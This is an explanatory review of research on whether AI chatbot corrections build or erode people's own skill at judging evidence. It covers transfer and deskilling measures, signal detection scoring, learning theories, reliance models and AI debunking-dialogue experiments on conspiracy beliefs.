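# Does being corrected by AI build or erode people's own skill at evaluating evidence?

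## What "building" and "eroding" skill mean, and how to measure them

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to check whether something they have heard is true, and sometimes the answer corrects them. A correction is an exchange in which an AI gives evidence, a verdict or both, meant to move a person from a false belief to a true one. Researchers in psychology, education and computer science have begun to ask how such exchanges affect a person's evaluation skill, which is the ability to judge whether evidence supports a claim, including a new claim on an unfamiliar topic. Because "building" and "eroding" a skill are loose terms, two studies can seem to disagree when they have measured different things.

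Suppose a woman who rarely exercises believes a trial has proved that a sports drink improves the performance of people like her. She asks a chatbot, which finds the trial and points out that all the participants were trained athletes, so the trial doesn't show whether the drink helps people who don't train. She gives up the belief. A week later, a friend recommends a reading app for adults learning a second language, citing a randomised trial in which the app worked. This time she has no chatbot, only a description of the trial, in which the participants were children.

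*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) uses these two claims to distinguish a stored answer from a rule. If the woman still knows a week later that nobody has tested the drink on people like her, she has a retained correction, meaning a corrected belief about one specific claim. If the earlier exchange taught her to ask whether the people in a trial resemble the people in the claim, and she now asks this about the app, that is transfer, meaning better unaided judgement of new claims as a result of earlier practice. She could have either without the other, since she might forget the drink and still ask the right question about the app, or remember the drink and download the app without asking it. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms "object-level learning" and "metalearning".

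For the skill to transfer, she also has to notice when a new claim calls for the rule, because nobody at the friend's table will tell her to check the population. Trattner points out that noticing this unprompted is harder than applying a rule when someone says which one to use.

Suppose instead that she can't evaluate the app trial on her own, though with the chatbot she would have seen the problem in seconds. She then depends on the chatbot for this kind of judgement, but it may not have deskilled her. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, and she may never have been able to evaluate a trial. To establish deskilling, we would have to know that she used to ask who was in a trial and no longer does.

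Some further terms describe what she does while the chatbot is at hand. Offloading is handing the mental work over to it, which is often sensible. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, as she would have done if its answer about the drink had been false and she had accepted it. Complacency is checking it less than its error rate warrants. Overreliance and complacency may each weaken her skill over time, but a person can be complacent for an afternoon without losing any skill. All of this affects her epistemic interests, which are her interests in having true beliefs, in placing her confidence and trust well, and in being able to judge for herself. The chatbot's answer about the drink plainly helped with her beliefs, but its effect on her own judgement is harder to find out.

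The first half of her story is common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024 (on a slightly different question), and that 24% use them daily. Among all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 20% to get diet and fitness information. 60% read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so many people read an AI's account of the evidence without opening a chatbot.

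Searching for information is broader than checking a claim. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey, provides a closer figure. It found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. A third of those users, or roughly 3% of all respondents, ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. In the 27 markets where the survey asked about it, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. Since 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, that is under half of the users.

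### Why performance during help is a poor guide

Research on learning gives strong reasons not to infer people's skill from how well they judge claims while the AI is helping them, although that is the easiest thing to measure. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) uses "learning" only for relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer, and "performance" for what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. It reviews experiments in which the two move in opposite directions.

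One of these, from 1968, closely resembles the chatbot case. Participants practised tracking a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding their movements and some without. The guided group did better in training and on the first tests afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group was no better than people who had only watched. A teacher might call the guidance a scaffold, which is temporary support that helps a learner do a task, but in this experiment most of the skill didn't last after the support was withdrawn.

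Memory for facts shows a similar reversal. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students read prose passages and then either reread them or try to recall them without feedback on their errors. The rereaders remembered more on a final test five minutes later. After two days, and again after a week, the students who had practiced recall remembered more, even though they had recalled only about 70% of the material in practice and the rereaders had seen all of it twice. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an older experiment in which scores after repeated study fell from 50% at five minutes to 23% at two days, while scores after repeated testing fell only from 28% to 25%.

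Soderstrom and Bjork report that people commonly mistake smooth performance in practice for lasting learning, so asking the woman whether the chatbot has made her a better judge of trials would not help much.

These experiments don't show that AI help must do harm. Nobody in them was weighing evidence for a claim, and moving a joystick is very different from reading a trial report. People can also learn something without it showing in their performance at the time. Young children who searched a set of objects for a key were later quicker to find other objects in the set, although nobody had asked them to learn where those were. Similarly, someone who watches a chatbot explain what is wrong with a bad argument may pick up a habit that doesn't show in any score at the time. A score achieved with AI help is therefore the wrong measure of whether that help builds or erodes skill.

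### What a valid test needs

A later test is a better measure, and much depends on its details. Trattner (2026) sets out a protocol for one in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*.

The test has to use new claims. If the woman's examiner asks again about the sports drink, she may answer correctly only because she remembers what the chatbot told her. Churina and colleagues also note that repetition alone makes a statement seem truer, whether or not it is true. Someone who sees a false claim a second time may therefore believe it more, even if their reasoning hasn't changed. In their own follow-up, ten days after the first session and without the AI system, they gave participants in three of their four groups five repeated claims and five new ones, and scored the two sets separately.

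Trattner distinguishes near transfer, where the later claims resemble the practised ones in topic and type of evidence, from far transfer, where the same strategy has to work in a different field. Going from claims about sports drinks to claims about reading apps is far transfer. A test that used only more claims about sports drinks could show a gain that doesn't carry over to reading apps.

Skill also has to be tested after a delay, for the reasons the joystick and the prose passages show. Trattner suggests, for example, 7 to 14 days, and adds that a one-week test cannot establish effects that last for months.

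The test must also be taken without the AI or any equivalent AI. "Unaided" could still mean that people may search the web, that they get a fixed set of evidence to read, or that they have only the claim. Someone who does badly with only the claim may do very well with a search engine. Here, an unaided test means any test taken without the AI, and a study that reports one should also report what other help it allowed.

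Finally, a study needs a comparison group, which is the part most easily left out. Without one, if people's unaided accuracy falls over a month of using a chatbot, the reason may be that the later claims were harder or that the participants became bored. This makes the fall in unaided accuracy in a month-long MIT study, which had no group working without AI, difficult to interpret. Trattner asks for two comparison groups, one that practises on similar claims without AI and one that spends the same time on something unrelated. Comparing AI users with the group doing something unrelated shows whether practice with the AI helped at all, and comparing them with the group that practised alone shows whether it helped as much as the work it may have replaced.

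In everyday use, "erode" can mean that a person has become worse at evaluating evidence than she was. It can also mean that she is worse than she would have been if she had done the checking herself, which can be true even if she has improved.

### Discernment and response bias

Even a test that meets all these conditions can mislead if the scoring is careless. A person who calls every claim false will catch all the false ones without any skill at telling true claims from false ones. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, argue that research on fake news has often conflated discernment with response bias. Discernment is how well a person tells true claims from false ones, while response bias is a general tendency to answer "true" or "false" regardless of the claim.

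Their remedy is signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. In this theory, every claim seems more or less plausible to a person. True claims seem more plausible on average, but plausibility varies so much within each group that plotting true and false claims separately gives two overlapping bell curves. The person picks a threshold and calls every claim below it false. Discernment is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and response bias is the position of the threshold. She can move the threshold whenever she likes, but she needs skill to move the curves further apart.

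Two formulas recover these quantities from her answers. Let H be the share of false claims that she flags as false (her hits) and FA the share of true claims that she wrongly flags (her false alarms). The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. Then, assuming that both curves have the same spread:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

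A d′ of 0 means that she cannot tell true from false at all, and higher is better. A c of 0 means that she leans neither way, and on this scoring a negative c means that she is quick to flag. (Batailler and colleagues count a true story judged true as the hit. That reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ as it was.)

Now suppose that she takes a course in spotting misinformation, with a test before and after.

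| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims flagged | 70% | 80% |
| True claims flagged | 30% | 42% |
| d′ (discernment) | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| c (response bias) | 0 | −0.32 |

A researcher who tested only false claims would report a ten-point improvement, but the woman's discernment has not changed. She has become more suspicious of all claims, so she rejects more true ones as well as more false ones.

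How much this hurts her accuracy depends on how many of the claims she reads are true. If 90 of every 100 are true, she will catch one more false claim than before but wrongly reject about eleven more true ones, so her correct judgements will fall from 70 to about 60. This pattern has appeared in research on *Bad News*, an online game built for inoculation, which means teaching people to recognise misleading techniques before they meet them. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that, in all but two of the re-analysed data sets, the game made players more suspicious without improving their discernment.

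Signal detection in this simple form allows only two answers, "true" and "false". The right response to the claim about the reading app is to withhold judgement, since a trial in children cannot settle the question for adults. Tests that don't allow this response cannot measure that part of evaluation skill, which is the part the sports-drink exchange might have taught.

### The epistemic transfer effect and the tool-removal cost

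With a sound test in hand, there are two comparisons to make, and Trattner's framework gives each a name. The epistemic transfer effect (ETE) is the difference in later unaided accuracy on new claims between people who had AI-assisted practice and a stated comparison group. The tool-removal cost (TRC) is the difference in accuracy with and without the AI at one moment, among people who have already practised with it. Writing Y for accuracy:

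ETE = Y(later, unaided, after AI practice) − Y(later, unaided, after the comparison activity)

TRC = Y(now, with the AI) − Y(now, without the AI)

ETE and TRC are both averages over the same kinds of people and claims. To measure ETE, researchers vary what people did earlier and give everyone the same later test. To measure TRC, they vary whether the AI is available during the test, among people with the same earlier experience.

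In an invented example, three groups each begin at 60% accuracy on claims of equal difficulty. The first practises with an AI, the second practises alone, and the third does something unrelated. Straight after practice, the first group scores 85% with the AI and 60% without it. Some days later, everyone judges new claims unaided. The AI group and the group that did not practise both score 60%, while the group that practised alone scores 68%.

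The TRC of 25 points measures how useful the AI is, and it would grow if the AI's makers improved it while its users stayed the same. Although the number is large, it doesn't show a loss of skill, because the AI group is as skilled as when it began. The ETE is 0 against no practice and minus 8 against unaided practice. Practising with the AI therefore did no harm compared with not practising, but these people missed the eight points they would have gained by working alone. This loss applies only to people who would otherwise have practised alone.

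Trattner uses the phrase "verification on loan" for a large TRC combined with an ETE of practically zero, meaning that the user judges better while she has the tool but loses the advantage when it is removed. The phrase makes sense only relative to a named comparison. In Trattner's own example, later accuracy is 70% after AI practice, 70% after unaided practice and 60% after no practice, with a TRC of 20 points. Relative to unaided practice, the ETE is zero, so this is verification on loan. But the users score ten points higher than people who did not practise, so it would be odd to say that the AI had left them with nothing.

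A tool that helps people only while they use it can still be worthwhile. Trattner remarks that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. Transfer matters most when people use a tool repeatedly, there is a strategy to learn, they are likely to face similar claims without the tool, and mistakes are costly. Health claims often meet these conditions.

The worked examples use plain accuracy, which mixes discernment with response bias (see the previous section). Two groups with identical discernment could score 68% and 60% if the first had no response bias and the second were so suspicious that it accepted only about 26% of true claims and 6% of false ones. A bias that strong would be hard to overlook, but a milder one could easily account for a difference of two or three percentage points. It is therefore worth also calculating an ETE in terms of d′, and Trattner's protocol lists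 discernment among the outcomes to report.

The protocol also compares two AI designs. An answer-first AI gives its verdict at once, while an evidence-first AI shows the evidence and asks for the user's judgement before giving its own. Trattner illustrates the framework with a study that randomly assigned 552 American adults to an answer-first AI, an evidence-first AI or practice with sources alone. Everyone practised on ten health claims. After a median of eight days, 474 came back to judge sixteen new claims, with evidence to read but no AI.

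Right after practice, the two AI groups also judged eight claims, the first four with the AI and the last four without. Accuracy dropped from 88.6% to 69.2% in the answer-first group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group. Trattner cautions that these drops of about 19 and 28 points are not tool-removal costs (TRCs), because the unaided claims always came last, and fatigue or carry-over from the earlier claims may explain some of the decline. Measuring a TRC properly requires switching the AI on and off at random. The AI was also always right, so the results cannot show how people cope with one that errs.

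The delayed test was also inconclusive. People in the evidence-first group had somewhat lower odds of a correct judgement than people in the answer-first group (an odds ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.00). This difference was in the opposite direction from what evidence-first designs are meant to achieve, and it fell just short of statistical significance. The result does not establish that the two designs were equally effective, since a separate check on whether the groups were within five percentage points of each other was inconclusive too. The study also cannot show whether anyone's skill rose or fell, because it had no group without practice and used different claims at each stage.

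## What theories of learning and reliance predict

Research on learning supports two conflicting expectations about when an exchange like the sports-drink one can teach a general rule. Studies of worked examples suggest that beginners need a clear explanation, while studies of practice suggest that people learn little from answers they did not work out themselves. Trattner's Verification Learning Theory is an attempt to predict when each will hold for claims and evidence. It has the odd implication that a more accurate AI may teach its users less.

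### How a correction could teach

When the chatbot points out that the drink trial enrolled only trained athletes, it gives the woman a verdict and shows her how to reach it. Educational psychologists call a problem presented with the steps of its solution a worked example. *Beyond Problem-Solving* summarises research in which learners who studied worked examples made fewer errors and scored higher on mathematics tests than learners who only practised solving problems. The usual explanation is that working memory is limited, so a beginner searching for a solution has little attention left to notice what kind of problem she is solving. A worked example removes the need to search. If it has never occurred to the woman that it matters who takes part in a trial, she is unlikely to discover this just by reading the trial report.

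How much support helps depends on what the learner already knows. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more from high-support teaching, by about half a standard deviation, while those with more prior knowledge learned more from low-support teaching. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. "Expertise" here means knowledge of one narrow kind of task, so a good engineer can be a novice at reading drug trials. The reversal may also happen later in learning for a skill like judging evidence. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* cites studies of legal and clinical reasoning in which advanced learners still benefited from examples, possibly because less structured skills take longer to acquire.

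But learners have to study the example. According to *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise for Word Problems*, students may look at worked examples without following the steps. One remedy is to follow each example with a similar problem, which worked better than giving six examples and then six problems. *Learning from errors* reports that learners who explain the steps to themselves do better later on both similar and dissimilar problems. Someone who reads a chatbot's explanation and closes the window has seen an example but hasn't practiced on a similar problem.

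Varied practice should help too. *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992) describes an experiment in which people learned invented words such as "crinch", meaning to offend someone. Some people saw each word used in only one setting, such as a restaurant, while others saw it used in many. The single-setting group was better at recognising the concept in the familiar setting, but the other group was better at recognising new examples. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drink one day and an app the next gets similarly varied practice, if the same rule comes up often enough.

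A correction is also feedback on a mistake. Trattner cites experiments in which people were especially good at correcting errors they had been confident about, and remembered surprising feedback better. The woman's firm belief in the drink might therefore help her remember the correction. But transfer would require her to also get better at evaluating other claims.

### How a correction could leave people dependent

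As with the prose passages, people tend to remember what they have recalled better than what they have only seen again. In another experiment that Schmidt and Bjork describe, participants learned the names of people in photographs. For some photographs, they saw the name once and then had to recall it four times, at growing intervals. For others, they saw the face and name together five times. Half an hour later, they recalled 66% of the names they had practised recalling and 58% of the names they had only seen. Someone whose chatbot answers at once is like a participant who sees the name each time without having to recall it. However, the difference is modest, and learning a name is much simpler than learning a rule for judging trials.

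Research on movement gives a stronger warning. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite summarise the guidance hypothesis in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*. It holds that feedback helps when learners use it to reduce their errors and harms when they rely on it. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) suggest in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* that this happens because learners who are told after every attempt how far off they were may never learn to detect their own errors, and will not notice that they can't until the feedback stops.

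Schmidt and Bjork report an experiment that fits this. People practised an arm movement that had to take a set time. One group learned its error after every attempt, while others saw a graph of their errors only after every 5 or 15 attempts. The group with constant feedback was the most accurate in practice. Two days later, without feedback, the group that had seen its errors only after every 15 attempts was the most accurate. People learning the programming language LISP showed a similar result, and programming is closer to the sort of thinking that a chatbot might replace.

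The wider evidence for the guidance hypothesis is poor. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found that reducing feedback had no significant effect during practice or later. A related preregistered analysis of 37 studies, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, estimated the benefit of less feedback at 0.21 standard deviations on delayed tests and 0.06 on immediate ones. The difference between these two estimates could easily be due to chance (p = .47). In Schmidt and Shapiro's own first experiment, people who had received feedback on only a third of their attempts showed no significant advantage after two days. Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016), in *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, found that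 more frequent feedback was better when it was given as sound.

McKay and colleagues also judged the studies severely underpowered, with too few participants to detect effects of a realistic size. The hypothesis may therefore still be true, but it gives little support to claims about chatbots. The studies also differ from chatbot use, because their feedback came after the learner's own attempt, whereas a chatbot usually answers before its user has attempted anything. The recall experiments and the joystick experiment with physical guidance are closer parallels.

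The simplest argument for dependence is that people who ask a chatbot to check a claim don't practice checking it themselves. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) cites studies linking habitual use of satellite navigation to a decline in spatial memory. But drivers had to find their own way before satellite navigation, whereas few people looked up the trial behind an advertisement before chatbots. Someone who would have believed the advertisement loses no practice by asking a chatbot about it.

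### Verification Learning Theory

Trattner's theory, published in October 2026, combines these ideas for one setting. A person judges whether evidence supports a claim after an AI has given its verdict. She then reads a correct explanation, from a source other than the AI, that names the deciding rule. The theory's central idea is that what she retains depends mainly on the checks she makes herself, meaning her attempts to apply the relevant rule to the evidence before reading the explanation. An honest attempt counts even if it reaches the wrong answer, but copying the AI's answer does not, even if that answer is right.

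The sports-drink claim shows how the task can affect this. Suppose the AI says, correctly, that the evidence is insufficient. In what Trattner calls a verdict task, the woman has only to give her own judgement, so she can copy "insufficient" without reading about the trial. In a flip task, she has to say which of several changes to the trial would alter the right answer:

- running it in adults who do not exercise regularly
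- running it in younger trained athletes
- running it for ten weeks instead of eight
- measuring performance on a cycling test instead of a running test

Only a trial in adults who do not exercise regularly would make a difference. She cannot work this out just from knowing that the evidence is insufficient, so she has to compare the people in the trial with the people the claim is about.

Trattner then models how much she trusts the AI. Her perceived reliability R is

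R = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

where ρ₀ is the reliability she was told to expect, n is the number of verdicts she has seen, and m is the number that proved right. The constant κ says how many verdicts' worth of weight she gives to what she was told. Suppose that someone tells her that the AI is right 80% of the time, and that κ is 10. After twenty right verdicts, R is (8 + 20)/30, or 0.93. If four of the twenty were wrong, R is (8 + 16)/30, or 0.80. A warning that the AI makes mistakes therefore loses its force if she never sees one.

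Her trust affects whether she checks. The probability of a check is

q = T + (1 − T)h

where T is 1 if the task requires a check and 0 if she can copy the answer. The quantity h is her chance of checking when she has the choice. It falls as R rises and as checking takes more effort, and it rises with her confidence in her own judgement. With a flip task, q is 1 whatever she thinks of the AI.

Every practice claim then leaves a memory trace for its rule. If she checked, the trace has a weight of 1. If she only read the explanation, it has a weight of ε, which Trattner takes to be a small fraction. The strength of the rule at time t is

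A(t) = ln(e^β + Σ wⱼ(t − tⱼ)^(−dⱼ))

where β is its strength before practice, and wⱼ, tⱼ and dⱼ are the weight, the time and the decay rate of each trace. This form comes from existing models of memory, in which each use strengthens a piece of knowledge and the gain fades. Traces fade faster if the rule was already strong when she formed them, so checks spread over several weeks last longer than the same number in one sitting. When she later meets the claim about the reading app, a stronger rule makes her more likely to recognise that it applies, which draws her towards withholding judgement.

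### The accuracy paradox

An AI that is always right may teach people less about judging for themselves than one that sometimes errs, which Trattner calls the accuracy paradox. People trust an AI more when it is always right, so they check its claims less, and they remember unchecked claims less well.

Trattner simulated the theory with 1,000 sets of parameters, giving each simulated person 24 practice claims. With verdict tasks, people checked an average of 16% of claims when the AI was always right and 57% when it sometimes erred. With ε at 0.15, the middle of the simulated range, the 24 claims leave traces with a total weight of about 6.9 for users of the AI that was always right and about 15.2 for users of the one that sometimes erred. With flip tasks, the total is 24 for both.

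On a simulated unaided test 90 days later, users of the fallible AI scored a median of 3.6 percentage points higher than users of the perfect one. The score averages accuracy over claims that people should accept, reject and withhold judgement on. Telling users of the perfect AI that it made mistakes raised scores by 2.4 points. Giving users of the perfect AI flip tasks instead of verdict tasks raised scores by 5.8 points. So even if the theory is right, it would be better to keep the accurate AI and give people a task whose answer they can't copy from it than to make the AI worse.

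The paradox disappears with such a task, because people check every claim whether or not they trust the AI. It also disappears if people learn as much from reading an explanation as from checking (ε = 1), or if they keep copying an AI they know is unreliable. If catching the AI in an error halves what people learn from later explanations, the paradox reverses in 24% of the simulated cases, and people learn more from the perfect AI.

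Nobody has yet tested the theory. Trattner says the simulated figures follow from the theory's assumptions and "are no evidence that people learn as VLT says". Some of them, such as the equal results with flip tasks, are true by construction. Trattner's experiment with 552 adults does not test the theory either, because the AI in it was always right.

### Weak points and rival accounts

The assumption that ε is small is least plausible for novices, as Trattner acknowledges. Research on worked examples suggests that beginners learn a great deal from reading a good explanation, and most people are beginners at judging trials. The simulated benefit of flip tasks falls from 2.9 points when ε is 0.3 to 1.0 when it is 0.6, and to 0.2 or less when it is 0.9. The old disagreement over worked examples versus working things out is now in effect about the size of ε, which nobody has measured for claims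 and evidence.

The model also leaves out the harder step of recognising which rule a new claim calls for, because it assigns each claim the correct rule.

The theory also requires a correct explanation from an independent source after every claim, which everyday chatbot users rarely get. If the chatbot had been wrong about the drink, the woman would probably never have found out, so she would have been left with a false belief and no reason to doubt the chatbot. Flip tasks can also easily fail outside the laboratory, because she could ask the chatbot which change would matter.

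Even in the laboratory, several other accounts would explain much of the same data. The table shows the effect each predicts on later unaided judgement, compared with verdict tasks and an AI that is always right. The fourth column instead compares people who all do flip tasks.

| Account | Flip tasks | Warning of errors, verdict tasks | Warning of errors, flip tasks | Actual errors, verdict tasks |
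| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification Learning Theory | Gain | Gain | None | Gain |
| Doubt also makes checks or feedback more memorable | Gain | Gain | Small gain | Gain |
| Demanding tasks and corrected errors teach separately | Gain | None | None | Gain |
| Only corrected errors teach | None | None | None | Gain |
| Explanations teach as much as checks | None | None | None | None |

An experiment in which people learned more from a fallible AI would therefore rule out very little. Testing whether a warning alone helps would be more informative. Trattner also thinks the theory is most likely to be wrong about warnings, because they have protected users of automated aids less than experiencing a failure has.

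The theory will be harder to distinguish from the idea that doubt makes people think more deeply or attend more to feedback. Their predictions differ only for warnings with flip tasks, where a warning would add a median of just 0.9 points if doubt doubled what people learned from each claim. Trattner calculates that ruling out effects larger than 2 points would take about 530 people per group, and ruling out effects larger than 1 point would take about 2,100.

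A fallible AI might also make people warier without teaching them anything, which would again be response bias. When Trattner simulated a moderate increase in caution, accuracy fell by 9.8 points on claims that people should accept and rose by 4.3 points on each of the other two kinds of claim.

### When reliance feeds on itself

Verification Learning Theory describes a fixed course of practice. In ordinary life people also decide how often to use the AI, and that decision may depend on how skilled they are. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner whose skill s and reliance r (the share of tasks she hands to the AI) both run from 0 to 1. In slightly simplified notation, they change at the rates

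ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − r)(1 − s) − Δrs]

dr/dt = kr(1 − r)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

where a is the AI's skill, Δ sets how quickly skill decays without use, and k sets how quickly reliance adjusts. The learner improves through the tasks she does herself and gets worse through the tasks she hands over. She relies on the AI more whenever it outperforms her and less whenever she outperforms it.

Suppose two people each have a skill of 0.5 and use an AI whose skill is also 0.5, with Δ set to 2, as Huang and Vishnoi do. The first hands over 30% of her tasks to the AI and the second 40%. For the first, the bracket in the skill equation comes to +0.05, so she starts to improve. She is now better than the AI, so she relies on it less, practises more and improves further. For the second, the bracket is −0.10, so she gets worse, relies on the AI more and practises less. In the long run, this feedback leaves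 the first with full skill and no reliance, and the second with no skill and total reliance. If their reliance had stayed fixed at 30% and 40%, their skills would have settled at about 0.54 and 0.43.

A better AI makes the bad outcome more likely. For a person with a skill of 0.5, the tipping point in this example is a reliance of one third. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the tipping point falls to 11% or less, and both people end up without skill. This resembles the accuracy paradox, but in this model people lose skill because the AI takes over their practice, whether or not anyone checks its work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) makes a similar point about workers, arguing that as AI becomes more reliable, firms need human skill less often and workers have fewer chances to exercise it. In the simulations in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), periodic AI failures raised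 human capability 2.7-fold, as we should expect if failures force people to practise.

I would not read these extreme endpoints as forecasts, and Huang and Vishnoi describe their own model as stylised.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, every learner without AI eventually reaches perfect skill because an evaluator marks each attempt. People who check claims alone get no such marks and could repeat the same mistake for years. The model also assumes at first that people learn nothing from work they hand over to AI. When Huang and Vishnoi let them learn from the AI's output, the reliant group keeps some skill, but there are still two separate outcomes.

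If people do split in this way, an average might not show it. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) distinguishes a population that becomes locked into using AI from one whose members' skills diverge, and notes that the two can look alike. A study that finds no change in average evaluation skill should therefore also report whether the spread has widened.

Lambiotte asks whether a population that has come to rely on AI would ever go back to working without it. In the model, people copy peers who do better, and skill grows with practice and fades with reliance. Experts adopt AI only if its work is worth more than theirs. But once everyone relies on it, anyone who stops must start again with almost no skill, and will probably return to the AI before catching up. Under the default settings, people give up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth less than about 32% of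 an expert's. If they relearn twice as fast, this threshold rises to about 49%. How fast skill erodes does not affect it. For evaluation skill, this means that how long people take to relearn a habit, such as asking who was in a trial, matters at least as much as how long they take to lose it.

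## Debunking dialogues: what lasts and what spreads to other beliefs

Models of reliance cover months of claims, but most experiments on AI correction test one conversation about one belief. These experiments provide good evidence that a correction can last. A few also tested whether people became more sceptical of other claims, the closest they come to measuring transfer.

### How long a correction lasts

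In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Each person rated the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and then had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In the treatment group, the researchers told the AI to argue against the theory and gave it the person's reasons for believing it. In the control group, the AI discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs. The conversations lasted about eight minutes on average.

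In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. Treated participants lost about a fifth of their initial belief in both. The researchers followed up with people from the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound. About a third had dropped out by two months, but the treated people who left had started with much the same level of belief as those who stayed.

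In 2026 *Science*, which published the paper, issued a warning about its data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the screening criteria in the paper did not match those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. The researchers released a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the 20% fall and its persistence for two months still hold. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The detailed figures in this section come from the original paper.

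Corrections of more hostile beliefs seem to last less well. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues describe a similar experiment, run in January 2025 with 1,224 Americans and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Belief fell 13.1 points more among people who talked with Claude than in a control group. It fell 9.3 points more than among people who only received a message calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory, so the effect was not just a response to disapproval. About a month later, the researchers estimated that 49% of the effect remained. People who had talked with Claude mostly kept their new views. Their average belief rating was 82 before the conversation, 67 just after it and 70 at the follow-up. The effect shrank mainly because belief in the control group had also fallen.

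### Why people change their minds

The dialogues seem to reduce belief mainly through the evidence the AI presents. In *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025), 1,297 people had one of eight versions of the conversation. Belief fell even when the AI said it wanted to change people's minds, kept its answers short, or offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence.

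Who seems to be presenting the evidence matters less. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) go further and conclude that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI. So people are probably not simply deferring to a machine.

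Some of Boissin's participants discussed beliefs that lacked good evidence but did not involve a conspiracy, and confidence in these fell too. This shows that the method works on many kinds of belief, but because the AI argued against each one directly, it does not show that correcting one belief changes others.

These results are encouraging because they suggest that people with odd beliefs will respond to good evidence when they see it. But in all of these conversations the AI chose the evidence and explained why it mattered, as the chatbot did with the sports drink, so people did not have to do either themselves.

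### What spillover could mean

In the first of the 2024 experiments, participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Excluding any theory a person had discussed with the AI, average belief fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the treatment group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level. Costello, Pennycook and Rand take this as a sign that people had seriously considered and internalized the AI's arguments.

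That may be right, but there are at least two other explanations. People may have become more doubtful of anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory, which would be a response bias. Or they may now trust official accounts more and the websites and broadcasters that dispute them less. All three explanations predict less belief in false conspiracy theories, so a study has to include other kinds of claim to tell them apart.

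| What changed | Belief in a new false conspiracy theory | Belief in a real, well-documented conspiracy | Belief in a false official statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People reason better about evidence | Falls | Holds or rises | Falls |
| People doubt all conspiracy theories more | Falls | Falls | No change |
| People trust official accounts more | Falls | Holds if officials have admitted it | Rises |

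The 2024 experiment included three real conspiracies: the CIA's mind-control experiments (MKUltra), a US military proposal to stage attacks as a pretext for action against Cuba (Operation Northwoods), and the tobacco industry's concealment of the dangers of smoking. As a simple measure of discernment, the researchers subtracted each person's belief in the false theories from their belief in the real ones. This gap widened by 1.5 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .056).

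The spillover seems to have been mostly general doubt. Belief in the false theories fell by about 4.7 points relative to the control group, but the gap between belief in the real conspiracies and belief in the false ones widened by only 1.5 points, so belief in the real ones probably fell by around 3 points. This is a rough calculation, because the two figures come from different statistical models and slightly different sets of items. The researchers say another possible reason for the weak result is that people answered the three real items carelessly because they appeared among so many false ones.

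The choice of items also causes problems. One of the 15 supposedly false theories is that special interest groups are suppressing, or have suppressed, technologies for cheaper or cleaner energy. Rabb and colleagues use the same statement as an example of a true conspiracy. A person who stopped believing it would count as improving in one study and getting worse in the other. MKUltra, Northwoods and the tobacco cover-up are all now on the public record, so even a clear gain in discernment could have come from greater trust in official accounts.

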